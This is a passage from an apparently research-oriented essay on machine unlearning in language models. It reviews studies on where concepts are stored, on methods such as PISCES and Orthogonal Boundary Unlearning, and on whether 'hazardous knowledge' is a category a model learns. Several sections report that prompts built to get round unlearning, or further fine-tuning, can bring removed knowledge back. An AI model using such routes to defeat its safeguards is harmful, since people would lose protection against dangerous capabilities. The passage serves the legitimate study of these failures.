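If ordinary training already keeps some concepts in their own weights, nobody would need to build the separation in. Two studies looked for such concepts in finished language models. Both rely on the fact that part of each layer produces its output as a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\, v_i$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input, each $v_i$ is a row of weights, and $a_i(x)$ is how strongly the input activates that row. Multiplying $v_i$ by the matrix the model uses to predict the next word shows which words $v_i$ makes more likely.

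Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, searched two models with 7 billion parameters for vectors whose top words clearly pointed to one concept, such as Harry Potter. They call these concept vectors and treat them as traces of stored knowledge. To confirm that each vector mattered, they added noise to it, and they kept the 285 vectors for which this changed the model's answers about that concept but not about others.

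Gradient-based unlearning methods barely changed these vectors. In Llama 2, the similarity between a vector before and after unlearning was 0.999, where 1 means the same direction, even though the model had stopped answering many of the questions. Prompts designed to get round the unlearning made the same vectors more active. Both findings fit Qian and colleagues' idea of an inhibitor. Damaging one vector directly had a more selective effect. Llama 2's answers then scored 0.53 for overlap with its original answers on the target concept and 0.95 on other concepts.

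This is good evidence that some human concepts have a partly separate place in an ordinary network, but we can't infer much from it about how common such concepts are. Each model has 352,256 of these vectors, and Hong and colleagues deliberately chose concepts that were easy to locate. The score of 0.53 also shows that a lot of knowledge about those concepts is stored elsewhere. The researchers note that networks often store several concepts in overlapping directions, so editing one disturbs others.

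PISCES, a method from Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, tries to deal with that overlap. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network trained without labels to break activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. PISCES applies the autoencoder to each weight vector:

$$v_i \approx \sum_f m_f\, w_f$$

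where $w_f$ is the direction of feature $f$ and $m_f$ is how much of it the vector contains. The researchers choose the features whose top words match the concept, check them by hand, replace their $m_f$ with negative values, and put the rebuilt vector back into the model. The table shows results for 11 concepts, as a percentage of the original model's accuracy. The relearning text was about the concept but didn't contain the answers.

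| Model | Method | Target concept | Similar subjects | Target after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 51.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 79.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 85.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 93.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 103.1 |

PISCES gave the best results in every column, but at least half of the original accuracy returned after relearning. It worked best for golf, baseball and the Republic of Ireland, where the autoencoder had found features that closely matched the concept, and worse for uranium, where it hadn't found such features. Across the 11 concepts in Gemma, the better the features matched, the less the model could still answer about the concept (a correlation of −0.72).

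Since the autoencoder was trained without labels, its golf feature is better evidence of a human-like division than anything SGTM produces. But people found that feature by searching a very large set for ones that looked like golf. And a poor match for uranium could come from a flaw in the autoencoder, so it doesn't show that the model lacks the concept.

### Does it help to edit the right weights?

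Finding where knowledge is stored helps unlearning only if editing there works better than editing elsewhere. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025; not the group that ran the distillation experiments) tested this on the invented authors from TOFU. The study first compared weights chosen by three localization methods with weights chosen at random. Unlearning in the random weights gave a better trade-off between forgetting and retention.

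The locating methods might have chosen the wrong places, so the researchers built models in which they knew the right one. They trained a model on the authors to retain, then taught it the authors to forget by changing only a random 10% of the vectors $v_i$. To unlearn the authors to forget, they edited either those same vectors or another random 10%. With four unlearning methods and two models, both choices gave practically the same results, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

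When Lee and colleagues edited the other 10%, the vectors that stored what the model had learned about the forgotten authors did not change. The model still had all of that knowledge, yet it did as well on the tests as one whose knowledge they had edited directly. Lee and colleagues infer that effective unlearning doesn't depend on a fixed set of weights, but a more cautious reading seems better. The experiment shows that edits almost anywhere in the network can suppress answers, and that tests of the model's answers can't distinguish this from erasure.

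In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) added the test that could distinguish them. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups and let the text about each group change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the weights, apart from a few layers that they left out. This let them check whether unlearning changed the weights that held the details. Their score is the chance that a random weight from the right set changed more, or in a more telling way, than a random weight from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. SimNPO, the most effective of the ordinary methods, scored 0.515 in the smaller model. A method that they restricted to the right weights scored 0.915.

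They then fine-tuned the models on personal details of other people. The restricted method leaked the fewest of the forgotten email addresses. This suggests that choosing the right weights helps make removal permanent, even if it doesn't affect the immediate result. However, SimNPO resisted leakage equally well for phone numbers and driver's licences. The restricted method also used gradient difference instead of SimNPO, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of location. Running gradient difference on a random set of weights of the same size, as Lee and colleagues did with their methods, would show how much location contributes. The location may also need to be defined more precisely, since *Mechanistic Unlearning (2024)* suggests editing the layers that look up a fact instead of those that later extract it for the answer.

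### What it means to build the boundary in

SGTM can keep much of biology in one region, so if biology is hard to remove from an ordinary model, that can't be entirely due to the subject or the network's design. A developer who decides early enough can train a network in which the human label "biology" corresponds to a removable part, though the model will learn biology somewhat less well.

This doesn't make biology a natural division, because routing seems to work for almost any category when the labels are complete. Cloud and colleagues gave the digits 0 to 4 their own place, and Boglioni and colleagues did the same for groups of invented people with nothing in common. The features that PISCES and Hong and colleagues found are better evidence of natural divisions, because ordinary training produced them, but so far they cover single concepts such as golf, not a whole science.

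The overlap in ordinary models also doesn't show that they lack a concept of biology. Ordinary training rewards good predictions, so one weight that helps with both biology and cookery is as good as two separate ones, or better if weights are scarce. RMU's selective effect suggests that a network can recognise biology texts, perhaps only by their vocabulary, without storing its knowledge of biology in separate weights.

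## Is "hazardous knowledge" a category that a model could be expected to have?

A failed removal is evidence against shared concepts only if there was reason to expect the network to have the category. Such a reason is easy to give for golf, since it is a particular game that many texts describe. It is harder to give one for hazardous biology, because "hazardous" describes what somebody might do with the knowledge.

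### Which categories should a network share with people?

The natural abstraction hypothesis is about compact summaries that help a learner predict distant things, and Wentworth claims only that most human concepts are among them. Under this version of the hypothesis, some targets of removal experiments are much more likely than others to be categories that a model has.

A visual category such as "horse" is the kind a model could most be expected to have. Horses share a body plan, an ancestry and ways of behaving, so seeing part of one helps to predict the rest. A model could also be expected to have a concept of a named person. Stephen King's name, novels and interviews appear in thousands of documents, and a model that keeps track of who he is will predict all of them better. It's less clear what counts as knowledge about a person or a book. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) point out in *Position: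 The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* that "forget Stephen King" could cover his life, his works, quotations from them or discussion of the adaptations. Even if a model's concept of King matched people's, the developer would still have to choose how much to remove.

The hypothesis applies only partly to social attributes such as gender. Names, pronouns and voices all carry information about gender, so tracking it helps a model predict human text. But societies draw and use such categories differently, so the hypothesis gives more reason to expect models to learn the same regularities as people than to draw the same boundaries.

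The case for school subjects is weaker. Cells and viruses are good candidates for natural abstractions, but the line between biology and chemistry runs through biochemistry, and universities draw it where they do partly for administrative reasons. A language model may learn the line anyway, because people write separate textbooks for each subject. The model would then match the human division because humans wrote its training data, and a model trained only on laboratory measurements might not learn the same division.

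The hypothesis gives the least support to categories based on possible misuse. If researchers develop a vaccine against a dangerous virus, instructions for growing the virus become less hazardous, although neither the virus nor the instructions have changed. Some components of hazard, such as how easily a pathogen spreads and how often it kills, are good candidates for natural abstractions because they take few numbers to describe and matter all over the world. But both vary continuously, and nothing in the hypothesis suggests that a network would divide them where a security policy does.

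### Harm as something models learn

The opposing case is that a language model also has to predict human purposes. Its training data includes safety rules, court reports and thrillers as well as virology papers, and predicting this text requires some idea of what people regard as dangerous. Safety training then adds many examples of requests to refuse. A language model could therefore have a concept of harm even if a learner without human data would not.

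There is some evidence that a model could have such a category. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, discuss a "ripple effect" that Zhang and colleagues (not the group that designed the double-projection method) reported in 2024. Unlearning some kinds of harm can also suppress others that the forget set doesn't contain. For example, a model that unlearns the steps for theft may also unlearn the steps for making a bomb. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this happens because harmful responses are related to one another, even across types of harm.

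Theft and bomb-making share little technical knowledge, so the effect is hard to explain if the model groups its knowledge only by subject. However, what spreads may be a tendency to refuse, since changes to refusals also spread between categories in Mushtaq and colleagues' experiments. A model could recognise harmful requests as a group and still store what it knows about explosives with the rest of its chemistry. It would then have a human-like concept of harm, but no separate body of hazardous knowledge for a developer to remove.

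### Two circles and a star

Even if a model has a concept of harm, the developer has to pick it out with examples. Triantafillou and colleagues argue that researchers use "unlearning" for two different tasks here. Let $D$ be the training data, $A$ the training procedure, $S$ the forget set and $U$ the removal method. Untraining aims for

$$U(A(D), S, D) \approx A(D \setminus S)$$

which is a model trained without the particular examples in $S$. Unlearning aims for

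$$U(A(D), S, D) \approx A(D \setminus S^{\text{full}})$$

where $S^{\text{full}}$ contains every training example of the concept or behaviour that $S$ illustrates. Training is random, so $\approx$ means that the two procedures produce nearly the same distribution of models.

Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate the difference between untraining and unlearning with a data set of shapes, where the forget set is two circles and a star. After perfect untraining, the model still classifies both circles correctly because it can learn about circles from the others in the data. It gets the star wrong because few other stars remain. After perfect unlearning, it gets every circle and star wrong, including those outside the forget set.

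Untraining and unlearning differ most when the forget set contains typical examples. A model's memorisation of an example is the probability that the model labels it correctly after training on it, minus the probability after training without it. A picture of a cat mislabelled "chair" scores high, because a model would not call it a chair without having seen that label. If every example in the forget set scores near zero and has little effect on other predictions, untraining should leave the model almost unchanged, but unlearning may have to change it a lot. Methods built for untraining can therefore do badly at unlearning. Goel and colleagues, cited by Triantafillou and colleagues, found that such methods failed catastrophically when the forget set contained only some of the corrupted training data.

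Deleting one person's data is untraining, whereas removing hazardous biology is unlearning, in which the forget set is a small sample of what the developer wants gone. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that such a sample "doesn't uniquely specify" the behaviour. If the training data contain $n$ examples outside the forget set, each may or may not belong to the full target, $S^{\text{full}}$, so there are $2^n$ possible targets. With ten shapes outside the forget set, there are 1,024. "Circles and stars" is one of them, and if the data also include squares and triangles, so is "everything except squares". Each example in the retain set halves the number by marking one shape as outside the target.

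When several concepts fit the examples, which one gets removed depends on the method and on what the network treats as similar. If concepts form a roughly discrete set, as Wentworth claims, few candidates will be plausible and a small sample might be enough to identify the intended one. But a set of biosecurity papers is a good sample of several concepts, including virology, expert biology and scientific prose. When unlearning also removes ordinary virology, the method may have generalised sensibly from its examples to a concept the developer didn't intend.

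There may also be no correct $S^{\text{full}}$. Triantafillou and colleagues limit their definition to targets for which deleting a well-defined part of the data gives a meaningful reference model. They exclude general abilities such as detecting edges in pictures, which a model can learn from many different examples. Hazardous biology seems to fall between these two cases. For instance, O'Brien and colleagues' strong and weak filters define different reference models, and nothing inside a trained network shows which is the right standard.

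### When the target is a policy

Yoon and colleagues also want to separate the two tasks, but they assign the names the other way round. They would reserve "unlearning" for removing the influence of a precisely specified data set, and would call most other work suppression, editing, obfuscation or refusal. They place the WMDP benchmark under capability suppression, because its scores aren't based on comparing a model with one retrained without a defined set of documents.

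More importantly, they argue that targets are hard to specify mainly because the goal is a policy about what the model should do. Finding all the relevant documents is a lesser difficulty. A developer who wants a model to forget bomb-making has to decide whether to block only step-by-step instructions or also the chemistry behind them. Even a single fact requires such a decision. If the target is "Paris is the capital of France", the developer has to decide whether the model should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France.

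Two developers could start from the same model and the same forget set and want different things removed. If the model has a boundary near the target, that boundary can match at most one of their policies exactly. A mismatch with the other policy wouldn't show that the model's concepts differ from human ones, because the developers also disagree with each other.

*Generative Model Unlearning*, a survey by Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), lists how to specify the boundaries of an unlearning target as an open problem. Feng and colleagues propose that developers state which queries might bring out the target, which neighbouring behaviour must survive, and a criterion $h_T(x,y)$ between 0 and 1 that scores how far the target is present in output $y$ given input $x$. For a named person, the criterion could be a system that recognises faces or names. For a concept or an artistic style, they recommend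 a graded score because the boundary is often ambiguous. For a behaviour such as following harmful instructions, the score must depend on both the request and the answer.

Whether knowledge is hazardous may also depend on who is asking. The same answer to the same question can be harmless when a vaccine researcher asks and dangerous when someone else does, but $h_T$ has no variable for who is asking. The model usually lacks this information too, and neither it nor a removal method can act on the difference unless the text reveals it.

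### Dual-use science

These problems are most serious for dual-use knowledge, which has both beneficial and harmful applications. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) ranks unlearning targets by difficulty. Removing the effect of particular training examples is relatively straightforward, and removing general knowledge spread over many examples is harder. The hardest targets are abilities that arise when a model combines several kinds of knowledge, and knowledge that is dangerous only in some contexts.

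Their example of such an ability is a model that reconstructs a security exploit from basic programming concepts. As with the tiger rebuilt from "cat", "big" and "striped", removing those basic concepts too would take away knowledge the model needs for other things. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) says that the equivalent for chemistry, removing all the chemistry taught in high school, would probably be too broad.

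Removing hazardous knowledge can also make a model less safe. Barez and colleagues warn that a model without a detailed understanding of security vulnerabilities might fail to notice and avoid them in new situations. Attackers and defenders need the same facts here, so there would be no reason for a network to store them twice, even if its concepts matched human ones perfectly.

Barez and colleagues expect developers to revise their unlearning targets repeatedly as they discover new ways for a harmful ability to appear. They compare this to designing rewards for an AI system, where developers often have to rewrite the reward after the system exploits a loophole. We would expect repeated revision if "hazardous" stands for a list of outcomes to prevent. But developers also revise definitions of natural concepts, so the need for revision is only weak evidence for this reading.

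A narrower target might avoid some of these difficulties. In *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) argue for hard limits that apply in every context, such as a ban on detailed guidance for making human pathogens more lethal. A network could more plausibly represent such a limit because it depends on the content of the answer, not on the user's intentions. But the model would still need much of the underlying biology to answer legitimate questions, and the paper lists dual-use knowledge among the open challenges for its proposal.

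### Harmful and harmless uses of the same concept

WMDP tests hazardous questions and general knowledge separately, so it can't show whether a model distinguishes two uses of the same knowledge. Two newer benchmarks, BLUR (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) and ConceptGuard, address this overlap. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) cites both as confirming that standard methods struggle to suppress harmful responses without damaging closely related expertise.

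Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, built 2,583 pairs of harmful and harmless examples covering 68 concepts, most commonly cybersecurity, social engineering and disinformation. The harmful answers came from GPT-3.5. For each one, GPT-5 wrote a harmless question about the same concept and an answer of similar length and structure. Kale and Harris fine-tuned models on both halves, then tried four methods of removing the harmful half. Another language model scored the answers for harmfulness and helpfulness from 0 to 1. They call the helpfulness score minus the harmfulness score "contextual separation". The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B.

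| Version of the model | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Fine-tuned on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Then gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Then SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Then UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Then RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Fine-tuned on the harmless half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The best unlearning method achieved only half the separation of the reference model in the last row. RMU had higher separation than the original Llama model, but only because its answers were more helpful, probably as a result of fine-tuning on harmless examples. The RMU model was also more harmful than the original, so its higher separation is weak evidence that unlearning taught Llama to distinguish the two uses. In the Qwen family, RMU's separation rose from 0.26 with 3 billion parameters to 0.53 with 32 billion.

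The differences between concepts are better evidence about boundaries. In the smallest Qwen model, anonymity and social media were among the three best-separated concepts under all four methods, and robotics and surveillance were always among the three worst. In Llama, encryption, social engineering and telecommunications ranked highest under every method. Automation was always near the bottom in Llama, but it was among the top three in Qwen under three of the four methods.

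This pattern holds across methods but not across models, which suggests that separability depends on how a particular network learned a concept. If there were a natural boundary between harmful and harmless automation, we would expect both models to learn it. However, the scores also depend on how well each model answers harmless questions about a topic, so Qwen may simply have known less about robotics.

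Kale and Harris acknowledge that style could act as a shortcut, since GPT-3.5 wrote one half of the answers and GPT-5 the other. They also excluded inherently malicious topics such as explicit bioterrorism, so the results mostly concern lesser harms like fraud. The main results also don't distinguish unlearning from untraining, because the forget set contained all the harmful examples from fine-tuning and the test questions came from those examples. The results therefore don't show whether removal would extend to harmful uses that the developer hadn't listed.

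### Protecting the harmless side

Ronchetti's method, Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning, tries to guarantee that removal leaves harmless uses alone. It appeared in October 2026 as a single-author preprint. The method runs harmless questions through the model and records the activations $h$ that enter a chosen weight matrix $W$. It averages their products over $N$ tokens,

$$K = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} h_t h_t^{\top}$$

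and finds the smallest set of perpendicular directions, the columns of $V$, that accounts for a chosen share of the activations' total squared length, usually 95%. In the layers Ronchetti edited, this took only 8% of the dimensions on average. Any change $\Delta W$ to the weights then passes through a projection that discards those directions:

$$W' = W + \Delta W\,(I - VV^{\top})$$

If an activation lies entirely within the protected directions, so that $h = Vc$ for some vector $c$, then $(I - VV^{\top})Vc = Vc - Vc = 0$ and the edit has no effect on it. Real harmless activations also have a small part outside these directions, which the edit can still affect.

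Suppose harmless requests produce the activation $(2, 0)$ and harmful ones produce $(2, 1)$. The projection removes the protected direction, which here is the first axis, so the harmless activation becomes $(0, 0)$ and the harmful one becomes $(0, 1)$. An edit can then change only the response to harmful requests. If harmful requests also produced $(2, 0)$, no permitted edit could affect them. The method therefore works only if the network already represents harmful and harmless requests differently, but the difference can be of any kind, including one of wording.

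Ronchetti took the harmless questions from ConceptGuard and made the edits by gradient ascent on 800 cybersecurity passages from the WMDP forget set. The table shows percentages before and after the edits. Compliance is the share of held-out harmful ConceptGuard requests that the model didn't refuse.

| Model | Harmful compliance | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5 → 3.9 | 49.3 → 48.0 | 73.9 → 72.9 |
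| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6 → 23.3 | 41.1 → 40.6 | 57.1 → 56.3 |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0 → 66.9 | 38.4 → 28.1 | 52.4 → 32.3 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8 → 99.6 | 42.7 → 42.1 | 58.0 → 58.2 |

The method worked well on only one of the four models, and even there it hardly affected WMDP accuracy. Ronchetti concludes that it mainly steers the model towards refusing and doesn't erase the facts. His relearning test is hard to interpret because the drop was so small. The edited Qwen model didn't regain its lost accuracy in 100 steps of further training, but it had lost only about one percentage point, roughly the standard error on a test of 1,987 questions.

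All four models still answered at least 99.8% of the harmless requests, but this measure counts any response that isn't a refusal, however bad. Granite's score on it didn't fall even though the model lost 20 points on MMLU. Ronchetti also trained Qwen the same way without the projection, and it still answered as many harmless requests as before. His experiments therefore don't establish that the projection protects harmless uses. Grading the quality of the answers would be a better test.

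### A learned boundary or a supplied one?

Ronchetti may have supplied the boundary himself, since the harmless examples helped define what the edit should spare. He describes the boundary as a product of how he constructed the prompts, not as something he measured in the activations. But his training used only the harmless half of the ConceptGuard pairs, and the other side of the boundary came from cybersecurity passages. Only about 12% of ConceptGuard's pairs are about cybersecurity, yet Qwen refused far more of the harmful requests overall, much as in the ripple effect.

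The four models' behaviour before editing suggests why. Qwen already refused 77.5% of the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones, while SmolLM3 refused almost nothing before or after the same procedure. Ronchetti infers that the edit makes the model's usual technical answers less likely, so a model that already tends to refuse will refuse instead. If he is right, Qwen's boundary between harmful and harmless requests was largely there before the edit, rather than created by the paired examples.

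The source of Qwen's boundary is less clear. The most likely one is safety training, in which case people supplied the boundary through an earlier set of examples. Qwen would then have learned a concept of which requests to refuse, but that wouldn't be a reason to expect the same boundary in models without such training. The boundary also doesn't show that Qwen stores hazardous facts separately from other facts, since Qwen's WMDP score barely changed.

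A better test would use several models that have had no safety training. Researchers could write harmful and harmless requests in the same style and fit a classifier to each model's activations for some topics, such as fraud and explosives. They could then test the classifier on other topics, such as surveillance. If this worked in every model, ordinary text would be enough to teach a general concept of harm. If the classifier worked only on the topics used to fit it, the activations would more likely reflect the subject or the wording.
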